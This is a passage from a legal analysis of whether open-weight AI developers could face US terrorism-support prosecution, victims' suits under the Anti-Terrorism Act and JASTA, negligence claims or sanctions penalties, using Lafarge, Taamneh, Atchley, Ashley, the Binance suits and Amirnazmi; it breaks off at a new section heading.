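The remaining route is wilful blindness, the rule that people who deliberately avoid learning a fact can be treated as knowing it. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law, the Supreme Court set two conditions. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that the fact is true, and must take deliberate steps to avoid finding out. Publishing weights leaves a developer unable to see its users, but most developers publish for other reasons, such as attracting customers or helping researchers.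 A prosecutor would want clearer evidence of deliberate avoidance, such as a manager's message telling staff not to open reports about extremist users. The company would also have to suspect something fairly specific, because a general belief that bad people download models would raise the problem in the table again.

### Lafarge and companies that know their counterparty

The leading corporate case is that of Lafarge, a French cement manufacturer that kept a plant running in northern Syria during the civil war by paying the armed groups that controlled the area. In October 2022 Lafarge and its Syrian subsidiary pleaded guilty in a federal court in Brooklyn to conspiring to provide material support to Islamic State and the Nusra Front, and agreed to pay about $778 million. Lafarge was the first company to plead guilty to this charge in the United States.

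A French criminal trial followed, and in April 2026 a Paris court convicted Lafarge and eight individuals of financing terrorism and violating sanctions. Kiefer and Lavite (2026), in *An unprecedented verdict*, put the payments at €5.5 million in 2013 and 2014. Both are lawyers who work for Sherpa and the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, which campaign for corporate accountability. The defendants had said that they did not know about the groups' terrorist activities (Justice Rapid Response, *French Cement-Maker Lafarge Found Guilty of Financing Terrorism in Syria*), but the judges did not accept this. They found that the former chief executive, Bruno Lafont, "approved the principle of doing business with terrorist entities" (quoted in *War and business*, 2026), and sent him to prison for six years.

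The French convictions are not final. Global Cement's *Lafarge to appeal conviction for financing terrorist groups in Syria* (2026) reports that the company and all eight individuals have appealed. It also reports that the company was fined €1.13 million, the maximum for the charge, and received a customs fine of €4.57 million. The American penalty was more than a hundred times the two combined, which helps explain why lawyers for international companies watch section 2339B so closely.

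The Lafarge case shows that a commercial motive is no defence, since the company wanted to sell cement and had no interest in the groups' cause. The case is much less useful as a guide to anonymous recipients, because Lafarge's managers knew whom they were paying and went on paying them for more than a year. It also didn't test the limits of the American statute, because the company gave up the chance to argue about them when it pleaded guilty. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a company that sold hosted access or a support contract to a customer it knew to be acting for a designated group. Developers that publish weights often sell such services too, and these services carry more risk under section 2339B than publishing the weights for free does.

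### A longer list of groups

The number of groups that a company might unknowingly deal with has grown quickly. The State Department's first list, published in 1997, had 30 names. According to Task & Purpose, a military news site, the department added 18 in the decade before Donald Trump's second term, and none between December 2021 and his return. The Washington Times (2025) counted 25 additions in 2025 alone, including 15 groups that operate in the Western Hemisphere. No earlier president had added more than six in a year.

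Most of the change to the US list of foreign terrorist organizations comes from treating criminal gangs as terrorists. Verza (2026), in *Trump list of US-designated 'foreign terrorist organizations' in Latin America*, reports that the list included 22 Latin American and Caribbean criminal groups by 13 November 2026, and that the aim is to put more pressure on the gangs and anyone the United States regards as helping them. The 22 include Brazil's two largest criminal organisations, Comando Vermelho and Primeiro Comando da Capital, which the State Department designated in May, according to the law blog Financial Services Perspectives (2026). *FTO Logos and Emblems, as of July 2026* (2026), a chart from ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, also includes European anarchist groups. Few groups are removed from the list, although Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, the Syrian group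 that grew out of the Nusra Front, came off it in July 2025.

The gangs may matter more to developers than the jihadists do, because the gangs have money, run businesses and operate in countries with many programmers. A small company in São Paulo that asks for help with a model could belong to one of them, and a salesperson there may well have heard local rumours. A developer could more easily dispute knowledge in such a case, because a supplier can know that a customer is a drug trafficker without knowing that the US government has designated his gang or regards its crimes as terrorism.

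Liability also depends on timing. A developer that publishes a model in January does not become a criminal because the State Department designates one of its users in June. But if the developer has a support contract with that user, any help it gives after learning of the designation could be a crime.

The growth of the list also weakens one of the Supreme Court's reasons for upholding section 2339B. The majority gave weight to the fact that the number of designated groups had always been limited. The number is still limited, strictly speaking, and I do not think a court would strike the section down on this ground. But the growth gives judges another reason to keep requiring a real connection between supplier and group.

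### The three variants of the test case

In the first variant, the company had published the weights, had test results on explosives and knew of no terrorist user. A conviction is very unlikely under section 2339B because the company supplied nobody in particular, and under section 2339A because it did not know that anyone would use the model for a bombing. The test results would look terrible in the press after the attack, and an ambitious prosecutor might open an investigation because of them. I would still expect a judge to dismiss any charges before trial, and free-speech arguments about publishing code would strengthen the defence.

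The second variant is much less certain. The company received a credible warning that the group was using its model, kept the file online and issued an update. After the warning, the company no longer has to guess whether this group is among its users. If managers thought the warning was probably right and chose not to look into it, wilful blindness might establish any knowledge still missing. The update is the prosecutor's best evidence, because the company supplied something new when it already knew the group might take it.

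The company's defence would be that it still released the update to everyone. It had no contact with the group and could not have withheld the file from the group's members without withholding it from all its other users. Its lawyers could also point out that section 2339B requires banks that discover they are holding a terrorist group's money to keep hold of it and report it to the Treasury. Congress created no similar duty for software companies, which suggests that a developer does not commit a crime merely by failing to act on a warning. The Supreme Court took a similar view of inaction by social media companies in *Taamneh*, a civil case.

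I think the defence would probably win, but I am much less confident than in the first variant. Small changes in the facts could reverse the result. If the update fixed a fault that a member of the group had reported, it would look like coordination. If the warning had described a planned bombing, the company might also face prosecution under section 2339A. A sensible company would pass the warning to the FBI, keep a record of what it did, and at least consider suspending downloads while it investigated.

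In the third variant, members of the designated group asked for help running the model, and employees who knew of their membership gave them technical advice directly. A conviction is a real possibility here. Nobody mentioned a bomb, which would defeat a charge under section 2339A but is no defence under section 2339B after the Supreme Court's decision in Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project. Courts can also hold the company responsible for what its employees do in the course of their work and partly for its benefit.

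The defence could reasonably argue that the employees' answers contained only general knowledge. Telling someone how much memory a model needs may meet that description, but spending an hour diagnosing a failed installation almost certainly requires specialised knowledge. The defence could also argue that the employees helped individuals and not the organisation. A gang member who wants a chatbot for his sister's restaurant is not obviously asking on the gang's behalf, and such cases will become more common as the list grows. It would be harder to persuade a jury of this if the members had gone on to use the same installation to plan a bombing.

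The employees would face up to 20 years in prison. The maximum would rise to life only if the government showed that the deaths resulted from their help, but the group might well have managed without it, since it could have found installation instructions on programming forums.

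## Could victims of an attack sue the developer?

American victims of terrorism can sue companies that helped the attackers, and recover three times their losses if they win. A developer that had only published weights would probably get such a suit dismissed before trial, because the Supreme Court held in 2023 that a company does not become an accomplice merely by offering terrorists the same service it offers everyone else. The outcome is less certain for a developer that dealt directly with a terrorist group or kept supplying it after a warning. Federal appeals courts disagree about what victims must show in such cases, and the Supreme Court is considering whether to resolve the disagreement.

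### Who may sue, and over what

The Anti-Terrorism Act lets any US national sue over an injury "by reason of an act of international terrorism", and a dead victim's heirs may sue too. Winners recover triple damages and their legal fees. If ten families each proved a loss of $5 million, the defendant would owe them $150 million plus fees.

*Ashley v. Deutsche Bank Aktiengesellschaft* (2025), a decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, quotes the definition of international terrorism. The act must be violent or dangerous to human life, and it must break American criminal law or be one that would do so if committed in the United States. It must also appear intended to intimidate civilians or influence a government, and it must take place mainly abroad or cross national borders. The bombing in the test case meets every part of this definition. If an American with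 no foreign links used the same model to attack an American shopping centre, the victims would probably have to rely on ordinary state law.

Congress did not originally say whether victims could sue people who help terrorists. Some courts took this silence to mean that they could not, as Judge Pillard (2026) recounts in *Atchley v. AstraZeneca UK Limited*. In 2016 Congress passed the Justice Against Sponsors of Terrorism Act (JASTA), which allows suits against anyone who "aids and abets, by knowingly providing substantial assistance". It applies only if a group already designated as a foreign terrorist organization at the time "committed, planned, or authorized" the attack.

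Victims of a lone extremist who admired Islamic State but never had contact with it would struggle to meet that condition. But the listed group need not carry out the attack itself. In Atchley, the attackers belonged to Jaysh al-Mahdi, an Iraqi militia, and the suit could proceed because the victims alleged that Hezbollah, which was on the list, had planned and authorised the attacks. The recent listing of Latin American gangs also brings more attacks within the law. Fisch, Junck and colleagues (2026) warn companies operating in the region about this in *Litigation Under the Antiterrorism Act*.

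Victims generally have ten years to sue. If a group used a 2026 model in a bombing in 2030, victims could sue the developer as late as 2040. They may also be able to sue developers abroad. In Atchley, the D.C. Circuit appeals court allowed victims to sue foreign suppliers because the claims related to the suppliers' contacts with the United States. In April 2026 an American shipping company sued Chinese banks over a Houthi missile attack on one of its ships. A Chinese laboratory that publishes weights could face a similar suit, though collecting damages might be very difficult.

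Victims can also try to show that the company itself committed an act of international terrorism. This claim, called direct liability, doesn't require a designated group. Plaintiffs usually argue that financing terrorists or giving them material support is itself such an act, but that argument is hard to make against a software company. In *Atzili v. Islamic Republic of Iran*, a 2026 decision about the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected that argument because poor compliance controls are not violent or dangerous acts. The act must also appear intended to frighten civilians or influence a government, and an ordinary open-weight release does not. Aiding and abetting is therefore the more realistic claim.

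### Twitter v. Taamneh

On New Year's Day 2017 an Islamic State gunman killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They said the group had used the companies' platforms to recruit, raise money and spread propaganda, that recommendation algorithms had helped it find an audience, and that the companies knew this and did too little to stop it. The relatives did not allege that the group had planned the shooting on the platforms, or that the gunman had ever used them.

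The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies. Congress had told courts to judge JASTA claims by *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 decision about a burglar, Bernard Welch, who killed a man during a break-in. The *Halberstam* court held his partner, Linda Hamilton, liable for the death, although she did not know about the break-in in advance. She had kept the books and helped turn stolen goods into wealth that looked legitimate, and the couple had grown rich with no other source of income.

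Under Halberstam, the person the defendant helped must have committed a wrongful act that caused an injury. The defendant must have been generally aware of playing a part in something illegal, and must have knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong. Courts weigh six factors to decide whether the help was substantial: the nature of the act, the amount of help, whether the defendant was present, the defendant's relation to the wrongdoer, the defendant's state of mind, and how long the help lasted.

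In Taamneh, the Supreme Court told judges not to apply these factors mechanically but to ask whether the defendant took a "conscious, voluntary, and culpable" part in someone else's wrong. Strong evidence that the defendant knew about the wrong can make up for a smaller amount of help, and vice versa. The defendant must also have helped with the attack that injured the plaintiffs, unless its general help to the group was so pervasive that it was practically in a joint enterprise with the terrorists.

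The platforms had not come close to this. They dealt with Islamic State at arm's length, giving it the same accounts and algorithms as everybody else, and the families' main complaint was that they had failed to remove it. The common law rarely makes people liable for failing to act. The families' theory would also have made the companies liable for every Islamic State attack anywhere in the world. The Court pointed out that criminals also use mobile phones and email, and that creating those is generally not considered culpable.

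An open-weight developer could make much the same argument. It gives everyone the same file on the same terms, and it has even less of a relationship with a person who downloads the file than Twitter has with an account holder. The victims would answer that, unlike the Taamneh families, they can link the product to the attack. Pillard reads the decision as suggesting that the link might have been close if Islamic State had planned the shooting on the platforms, and in the test case the group did plan its bombing with the model.

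This difference matters because a court can more easily infer that a defendant participated culpably when its help bears directly on the attack. But the victims would still need evidence that the developer did something blameworthy. A shop does not become an accomplice to a stabbing just by selling the kitchen knife used in it, even though the knife is closely connected to the attack.

### How the appeals courts divide

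The plaintiffs in Ashley were Americans injured in bombings and other attacks in Afghanistan, and relatives of people killed in them. They sued three international banks, mainly over money laundering and tax fraud whose proceeds allegedly reached al-Qaeda and the Taliban. One of their claims is a good comparison for open-weight models.

Two Pakistani companies made calcium ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that farmers used lawfully. Smugglers took some of it into Afghanistan. American commanders concluded that insurgents got about 1 percent of the output, and that the explosives they made from it went into around 80 percent of improvised bombs and caused about 90 percent of American casualties. The US government asked the companies to add a colour or smell to help border guards detect the fertiliser, and offered to pay, but they refused. In January 2013 an American general told senior executives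 of Standard Chartered, which banked for both companies, about the bombs and urged them to stop serving the companies, but the bank continued.

Those are the plaintiffs' allegations, which judges must accept as true when deciding whether to dismiss a case at the start. The Second Circuit still threw the case out. According to the law firm Freshfields, the court required a "concrete nexus" between the defendant's conduct and a terrorist attack, and held that assisting a group's activities in general was not enough. It also looked for an intent to further the group's violence, but found none.

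This should reassure a developer in the second variant of the test case, where the company received a credible warning, because even a personal warning from a general did not make the bank liable. But the comparison is imperfect because the bank served the companies that made the fertiliser smugglers diverted, while a developer is in the position of those companies. The plaintiffs did not sue the fertiliser makers, so the court did not need to decide whether the makers could be sued.

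In January 2026 the D.C. Circuit let the Atchley case go ahead. The victims had sued drug and medical-equipment makers, including AstraZeneca, Pfizer and Johnson & Johnson, that sold supplies to Iraq's health ministry between 2004 and 2013. They alleged that Jaysh al-Mahdi controlled the ministry, and that the companies paid it bribes of about 20 percent of each contract and gave it free goods to sell on the black market. Some American officials called the militia "The Pill Army" because it sometimes paid its fighters in drugs. The companies' local agents had to sign contracts at the ministry's headquarters, which had armed fighters in the halls and "Death to America" slogans on the walls.

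Under Judge Pillard's reading of Taamneh, the closer the help is to the attack, the less blame is needed to hold the defendant liable. Someone who drives a bomber to the target may be liable on fairly modest evidence about his state of mind, while someone who gave the group office furniture two years earlier would be liable only if he meant it to help with killing. The drug companies fell in between. Nobody could trace a particular bribe to a particular bomb, so the court required stronger evidence of blame. It found that evidence in the size of the payments, their illegality, and their continuation for years while newspapers reported where the money was going.

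The opinion also requires that the company knew the group would use the company's help to commit further terrorism, or that the help would make further terrorism materially more likely. Knowing that the help was going to a terrorist organisation is not enough. But the victims need not prove that the company wanted the attacks to succeed.

The two courts therefore differ on intent. They also differ on whether general funding can be linked to attacks. The D.C. Circuit accepted the argument that a group can spend any dollar on weapons, and the Second Circuit rejected it. AstraZeneca's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), the companies' request for a Supreme Court hearing, describes this as a square split. The companies have an interest in saying so, because the Court is more likely to take a case when lower courts disagree. Fisch and colleagues think the different facts explain most of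 the difference in outcome, and this seems right. A bank that processes transfers for a customer is much less involved than a company that bribes a militia in person. But a plaintiff with a choice would still sue in Washington, and AstraZeneca complains that the act's venue rules make that easy.

The Supreme Court has not yet agreed to hear the case. On 9 November 2026 it asked the Trump administration for its views, according to Claims Journal's *Terror Suit Against Drugmakers Draws US Supreme Court Inquiry* (2026). The companies say they sold to the ministry with American encouragement, and that the law requires intent to help an attack succeed. The victims reply that the companies knew their bribes were funding attacks and kept paying.

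The government's position is hard to predict. In 2024, under the previous administration, it told the Court that the foreseeability of an attack does not establish the necessary link. During the Taamneh argument, however, a government lawyer had cited this case as an example of companies departing from their usual business. If the Court took the case and required intent, an open-weight developer would almost always be safe from JASTA claims unless it gave deliberate help. If the Court sided with the victims, developers would need to consider more carefully what they knew.

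### The Binance cases

Several suits against Binance show that a company can commit serious wrongdoing without becoming liable under JASTA. In 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to federal crimes over its compliance failures and agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion. Victims of terrorism then used much of the same evidence in their suits.

In March 2026 a federal judge in New York dismissed a suit against Binance by 535 plaintiffs over 64 attacks, according to Payment Expert (2026). The plaintiffs had pointed to $121 million in transfers through digital wallets allegedly linked to groups including Hamas and Islamic State. They also alleged that Binance had tipped off account holders with terrorist links after its own software flagged them. According to Freshfields' *Another Court Rejects ATA Claims After the Second Circuit's Decision* (2026), the judge followed Ashley in looking for an intent to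 encourage or aid the attacks, and did not find it. Binance's weak controls applied to every customer, and the plaintiffs did not allege that it had supplied weapons or advanced technology, or processed transactions for the means of attack. The judge allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint.

The other important dismissal came in May, in the Atzili case in Washington. Survivors of Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 and their relatives alleged that a contractor had identified Hamas-linked transactions on Binance as early as April 2019. They also alleged that in 2020 the company's chief compliance officer had told staff that a flagged customer could take his money and leave if he was a VIP. Although the judge had to follow Atchley, the decision more favourable to victims, he held that the help was neither substantial enough nor closely enough connected with the attack. Knowing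 that terrorists used the exchange was not enough. The dismissal was final for that court, and Binance's lawyers at Cahill (2026) count it as their third under the act.

Freshfields' *Crypto Platform Faces Anti-Terrorism Act Claims* (2025) reports that another New York judge refused in February 2025 to dismiss similar claims. He ruled before Ashley and has since let Binance renew its motion to dismiss. The third victory, in Alabama, was a dismissal over how the plaintiffs had drafted their complaint, and they have filed a new one.

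Unlike a developer that has published weights, Binance held its customers' money, could see their transactions and could freeze their accounts. If Binance was not sufficiently involved in the attacks, it is difficult to see how a developer with no customers could be, unless the closer link between the model and the bombing made up for everything else. The judge in New York listed advanced technology among the kinds of help that the plaintiffs had failed to allege. A victims' lawyer would certainly quote this, but the judge did not say that supplying such technology to everyone would be enough.

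### Guns, pirated music and surveillance

In the past two years the Supreme Court has rejected three more attempts to hold companies responsible for what their customers did. Only one of the decisions is closely relevant to JASTA.

*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) concerned a 2005 law that protects gun makers from most suits over crimes committed with their products. The law makes an exception for makers that knowingly break the laws on gun sales, including by helping dealers break them. Mexico argued that American gun makers had done this by supplying dealers who sold to traffickers. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the makers had sold to those dealers as they did to others, and failing to police the dealers did not amount to joining in their crimes.

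This reasoning carries over well to AI developers, because the Court applied the general law of aiding and abetting and relied on *Taamneh*. The Court contrasted Mexico's allegations with *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), in which a drug wholesaler gave a doctor special discounts on massive orders of morphine despite warnings from law enforcement. The AI equivalent would be a company that adapted a model for a suspicious customer, or encouraged him to use it more, after a warning from the police. However, AI developers lack the special protection that gun makers have. A developer that defeats an aiding-and-abetting claim can still face an ordinary negligence suit of a kind that a gun maker could usually stop.

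In *Cox v. Sony* (March 2026), a copyright case, record companies sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve subscribers after repeated notices that they were pirating music. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court held that knowing about the piracy was not enough to make Cox liable. A provider must have intended its service to be used for infringement, which means that it either encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

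The case decides nothing about terrorism, because JASTA has its own wording, which requires that help be given "knowingly". It does suggest how the present justices think about companies that serve everyone and receive complaints about a few users. It also suggests that somebody who strips a model of its safeguards and advertises it for making bombs would be in trouble, because they have tailored the product to a crime in a way that the original developer has not.

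In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (June 2026), members of Falun Gong, a Chinese religious movement, sued Cisco, saying it had built surveillance technology that let the Chinese government find and torture them. They sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law about violations of international law, and one of them also sued under the Torture Victim Protection Act. The U.S. Supreme Court held that judges cannot create new rights to sue under the 1789 law, and that the torture law doesn't cover aiding and abetting because Congress did not mention it.

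Congress expressly provided for aiding-and-abetting liability in JASTA, so Cisco does not change the law for American victims of terrorism, and the decision matters more to foreign victims. The bomb in the test case killed people who were not Americans, and their families cannot use the Anti-Terrorism Act. They might once have tried the Alien Tort Statute, but after Cisco they would have to use ordinary tort law or sue in their own country's courts.

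### Suits over hosted chatbots

Suits against OpenAI over mass shootings rely on state law about negligence and defective products, not on terrorism statutes. A company is negligent if it owes others a duty of care, fails to take reasonable precautions and causes harm as a result. The plaintiff doesn't have to show that the company meant any harm or even knew about the attack, if a reasonable company would have foreseen the danger and acted differently. In this respect, negligence is a bigger threat to developers than JASTA.

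One of them is the Florida State University suit described in the first section, in which OpenAI says that it could not have known the gunman's plans. In April 2026 Florida's attorney general also opened a criminal inquiry into the company, saying that prosecutors would have charged a person who gave the gunman the same answers. To convict the company, prosecutors would still have to prove that it had the required mental state, even though its employees probably never saw the conversation.

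Families of victims of the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, have a stronger argument. OpenAI had closed the shooter's account months earlier because of messages about violence, but did not tell the police. The families can therefore argue that the company had recognised the shooter as dangerous and could have warned somebody.

A company that publishes a model's weights cannot close a user's account or see conversations that might warn it of an attack, so a negligence suit would have to focus on the decision to publish. In the test case, the plaintiffs would argue that the company's own tests had shown that the model helped with explosives, and that a careful company would have removed that ability, delayed the release, or offered the model only through its own computers.

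This argument has merit. Someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground is not excused because he was absent when a child picked it up. But courts are often reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's deliberate crime, and many would say that the bombers' decision broke the chain of causation. Someone had also altered the copy that the group used, and manufacturers have a strong defence when a third party has substantially changed their product. That defence is weaker where the manufacturer could easily have foreseen the change, and developers know that people remove safeguards. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the attack would have failed, or killed fewer people, without this particular model.

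It is also unclear whether weights count as a product. Courts have traditionally applied product liability law to physical things, although in 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims over Character.AI's chatbot to proceed. A downloaded file that runs on its own resembles a product more than a hosted chatbot does. But it also resembles a publication, and American courts have generally refused to hold publishers liable for dangerous ideas in books. The suits over hosted chatbots may decide how judges classify a model's answers, but they will not settle whether a developer had a duty to keep its weights private.

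### Would Section 230 protect the developer?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, is the main legal protection for websites in the United States. It bars courts from treating the provider of an online service as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". If a user posts a bomb recipe on Facebook, a victim generally cannot sue Facebook for publishing it. The Second Circuit applied this rule to terrorism claims in *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a suit by victims of Hamas. Section 230 does not apply to federal criminal prosecutions, so it would not help a developer charged with material support.

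In *Gonzalez v. Google*, decided the same day as *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court could have said how far the protection extends. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains that the Court avoided the question by deciding the case on the same ground as *Taamneh*.

An open-weight developer would probably not get Section 230's protection. The developer made the weights, and the law counts anyone responsible for creating information "in whole or in part" as its source. A developer could argue that the model only rearranges text that other people wrote, though the model's ability to write instructions that appear nowhere in its training data weakens that argument. During the Gonzalez argument, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text would fall outside the protection. The developer also doesn't provide an online service to someone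 who runs the model on a laptop with no internet connection.

A site such as Hugging Face has a much better claim to immunity, because other people make and upload the files it hosts. In the test case, this could have the odd result that the site that distributed the altered copy is immune from the victims' suit, while the company that made the original, and had nothing to do with the alteration, has to defend itself.

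### The test case under Taamneh

The families of the Americans who died could bring a JASTA claim, since a designated group planned and carried out the bombing. The link to the attack is much stronger than in Taamneh because the group used the model for planning, though the developer could dispute whether the model's advice made any difference. The court would still have to use the six factors to decide whether the developer's help was knowing and substantial.

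**The nature of the act.** Courts ask whether the kind of help the defendant gave matters to the kind of wrong committed. Advice on explosives matters to a bombing. In the third variant, staff helped members of the group install and run the model. That help is less directly connected to the bombing, but it made the advice available. This factor favours the families.

The company's tests found some uplift, which a jury might consider substantial help. However, the Supreme Court criticised the lower court in Taamneh for focusing on how useful the platforms were to Islamic State instead of asking whether the companies had associated themselves with its actions. So even large uplift would not by itself make the company liable. The update in the second variant might add nothing if the group never installed it.

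**Presence.** This factor favours a developer that published its model's weights, because nobody from the company was there when the group planned the bombing or carried it out. A hosted chatbot might be a harder case, because the company's computers would have been answering the group's questions during the planning.

**The relation between the company and the group.** In the first variant, the company knew of no terrorist users and had no relation with the group. In the second, it knew who might be using its model but had no dealings with them. In the third, by contrast, staff personally answered members' questions. The D.C. Circuit placed great weight on the drug companies' "bespoke dealings" with the militia, and individual technical support is also bespoke, though much less sinister than bribery.

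**State of mind.** General awareness that some users are malicious would help the families very little, for the reasons given in the previous section. The company knew more after the warning, but courts in Washington require more than knowledge that a terrorist organisation is receiving help. The families would have to show that the company knew that the group would use the model for attacks, or that the model made attacks materially more likely. A warning that said only that the group was using the model to translate propaganda would not be enough.

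**Duration.** The drug companies allegedly made payments for almost a decade. In the first variant, the developer published the model once and did nothing more for the group. In the second, it left the file up for some months after the warning. In the third, the duration depends on whether staff answered one email or many.

The developer in the first variant would almost certainly win under both Ashley and Atchley, because it supplied the group the same way it supplied everyone else and knew nothing about the group. The developer in the second variant would probably win too. Leaving a file online is close to the inaction that the Supreme Court excused in Taamneh, the update went to everyone, and Binance escaped liability after ignoring more warnings. The families' best chance would be a suit in Washington, D.C., with evidence that the warning had mentioned an attack.

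In the third variant, the technical help that could convict the staff may not make their employer liable to the victims, because JASTA, unlike the crime of material support, requires help with the attack. A New York court following Ashley would probably dismiss the suit unless the messages suggested that the staff wanted the group to succeed.

A Washington court might well let the victims' suit proceed. The staff knew who was asking, the company knew from its tests that the model helped with explosives, and the group used the installation that the staff had got working to plan a bombing. A court could easily infer that the staff's help made an attack materially more likely. The company could reply that the employees who answered the emails had never read the test results, and a court might be unwilling to combine what different employees knew.

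Surviving a motion to dismiss would help the families even without a trial. They could demand the company's test records, emails and internal arguments about the release, and the prospect of triple damages would put considerable pressure on the company to settle. Relatives of the other victims could sue only for negligence, with ordinary damages, and could not use JASTA no matter how much the staff had known.

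## Does publishing weights breach sanctions?

Publishing a model's weights for everyone probably does not breach American sanctions, because Congress has barred the President from using sanctions to stop the export of information. But no court has decided whether weights count as information. If they do not, the Treasury could fine a developer that did not know it was dealing with a sanctioned person, although the same ignorance would protect it under the terrorism laws. Individual help with running a model falls outside the exemption, and a company that gives it to a sanctioned group has little defence.

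### Fines without fault

Most American sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). The President first declares a national emergency over a foreign threat. Under the section titled *Presidential authorities*, he may then block or forbid dealings in any property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs the resulting programmes. Some restrict nearly all trade with a country, such as Iran. Others target named people and organisations. Americans must freeze the property of those targets and may not supply them with money, goods or services.

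The United States normally puts foreign terrorist organizations on its sanctions list too, so the group in the test case would be on both lists. The sanctions list is much longer and includes financiers, front companies and hackers who don't belong to any terrorist organization, so a developer could face a sanctions case over a customer who would not concern a prosecutor under section 2339B.

Anyone who violates the rules, or causes someone else to, can face a civil penalty of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Inflation adjustments had raised the fixed sum to $377,700 by 2025. The civil provision does not mention intent, and OFAC applies strict liability, so it can fine a company that neither knew nor should have known whom it was dealing with.

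Twice the price of a free download is zero, so the fixed maximum of nearly $378,000 would apply to each violation. If OFAC treated a thousand downloads as a thousand violations, the theoretical maximum would be nearly $378 million. Its enforcement guidelines set a much lower starting penalty in ordinary cases, $1,000 for a transaction worth less than that, and reserve the largest fines for egregious conduct.

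A person commits a crime under IEEPA only by violating the rules wilfully, which in practice means knowing that the conduct is unlawful. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. By contrast, a person can violate section 2339B without knowing that the law forbids the help they gave.

### Is an anonymous download a dealing?

*United States v. Amirnazmi* (Scirica, 2011), an appeal over software sold to Iran, quotes a rule that forbids Americans to supply goods, technology or services to Iran "directly or indirectly". On an ordinary reading, a student in Tehran who downloads a model from a server in Virginia has received technology from the United States, even if the supplier does not know the student's name.

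American authorities have treated software downloads as sanctions breaches. In 2021 the German software company SAP agreed to pay more than $8 million to settle claims that it had broken the Iran rules. The Justice Department said that SAP and its partners had released American software, upgrades and patches to users in Iran more than 20,000 times, and that senior managers knew nobody was filtering downloads by location. But these were licensed products for business customers, and most of the downloads went to 14 companies that SAP's partners knew were Iranian fronts. OFAC is not publicly known to have fined anyone simply for posting free software to the whole world.

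If publishing weights breached sanctions, it would be hard to keep the same principle from applying to open-source code. People in Iran download American open-source code every day, and a rule that made each download a violation would put most programmers who publish code in breach. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, restricted some services for Iranian users in 2019 but left public code available, evidently because it thought public code carried the least legal risk. In 2021 it obtained a licence from OFAC to restore the other services.

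A developer could still reduce its risk by blocking downloads from Iran or North Korea. This would do little about a listed terrorist group, whose members may live anywhere and do not identify themselves, and it would not stop a stranger from reposting the file. In the test case, somebody outside the company altered the copy that the group used, so the developer's best factual argument is that it supplied that person, who then supplied the group. The word "indirectly" weakens that argument but does not quite defeat it.

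### The exemption for information

After American officials seized shipments of books and magazines from embargoed countries, Congress passed the Berman Amendment in 1988, which took away the President's power to restrict trade in informational materials. The Treasury interpreted it narrowly, and in 1994 Congress widened it to cover information "regardless of format or medium of transmission". The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs and CD-ROMs but not software. The list is not complete, however, and Treasury rules accept that software can qualify. One Treasury definition of informational materials, *OFAC 31 CFR 536.306*, excludes certain export-controlled items that are "not publicly available", which implies that free public files are more likely to be exempt.

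The exemption does not protect exports that the government controls to prevent terrorism or the spread of weapons. In 2018, Congress repealed the two export provisions that define this exception but left the references to them in place, so the exception's present scope is unclear. If the Commerce Department controlled published weights under its export regulations, the Treasury would argue that the exemption no longer covered them.

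*Amirnazmi* is the most useful decision on where the exemption stops. Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer and dual US-Iranian citizen, sold ChemPlan, a program that combined a database of chemical processes with a planning tool. Users entered their own figures to calculate what a product would cost to make. Dow Chemical was a customer. In 1997 Iran's state-owned petrochemical company bought a subscription for $64,000, and Amirnazmi travelled to Iran to demonstrate the program. He later met President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad and offered to help Iran build up its chemical industry. In 2008 he signed a new licence for $270,000 and promised technology for Iranian chemical plants. A jury convicted him of sanctions offences, bank fraud and lying to officials, and the judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

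Amirnazmi argued that ChemPlan was exempt as informational material. Treasury rules, however, withhold the exemption from material "not fully created and in existence" at the time of the deal. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld this limit, distinguishing mass-produced material, which the Treasury must leave alone, from material made for a particular buyer. A technician had testified that Amirnazmi tailored each package to the customer, and Amirnazmi had offered to adapt the program for the Iranian company. The court therefore thought a reasonable jury could have found ChemPlan unfinished. It assumed, without deciding, that software could be informational material.

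Published weights are highly standardised, because the developer finishes the file before release and everybody downloads the same one. The prosecutor's best reply is that people want a model for what it will write later. The trial judge in *Amirnazmi* treated ChemPlan's customised reports as evidence that it fell outside the exemption, and a language model produces a customised answer to every question. The defence would have to persuade a court that the developer exported only the finished file and that users made the answers themselves. This seems the better reading, since a spreadsheet program is finished before its buyers type in any numbers, but *Amirnazmi* does not settle the point.

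A developer that fine-tunes a model for a particular customer has a much weaker claim to the exemption, because the customer is paying for something that did not exist before.

The decision is also less secure than in 2011, because the Third Circuit deferred to the Treasury's interpretation under the *Chevron* doctrine, which the Supreme Court abandoned in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). A judge today would have to interpret the statute independently, and the words "fully created and in existence" come from the Treasury's rules, not the statute itself. This could help a developer whose model a court considered unfinished.

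A company called Legion Legaltech has already argued that AI models are informational materials, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The company made the argument in a June 2026 suit against the Commerce Department's order restricting Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The suit is an awkward test of whether that argument protects open weights. According to the essay, the Berman Amendment limits sanctions, but Commerce was using export rules that have no such limit. Anthropic also ran those models on its own computers, and the Treasury already restricts some cloud services in its Russia sanctions.

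### A talk in Pyongyang

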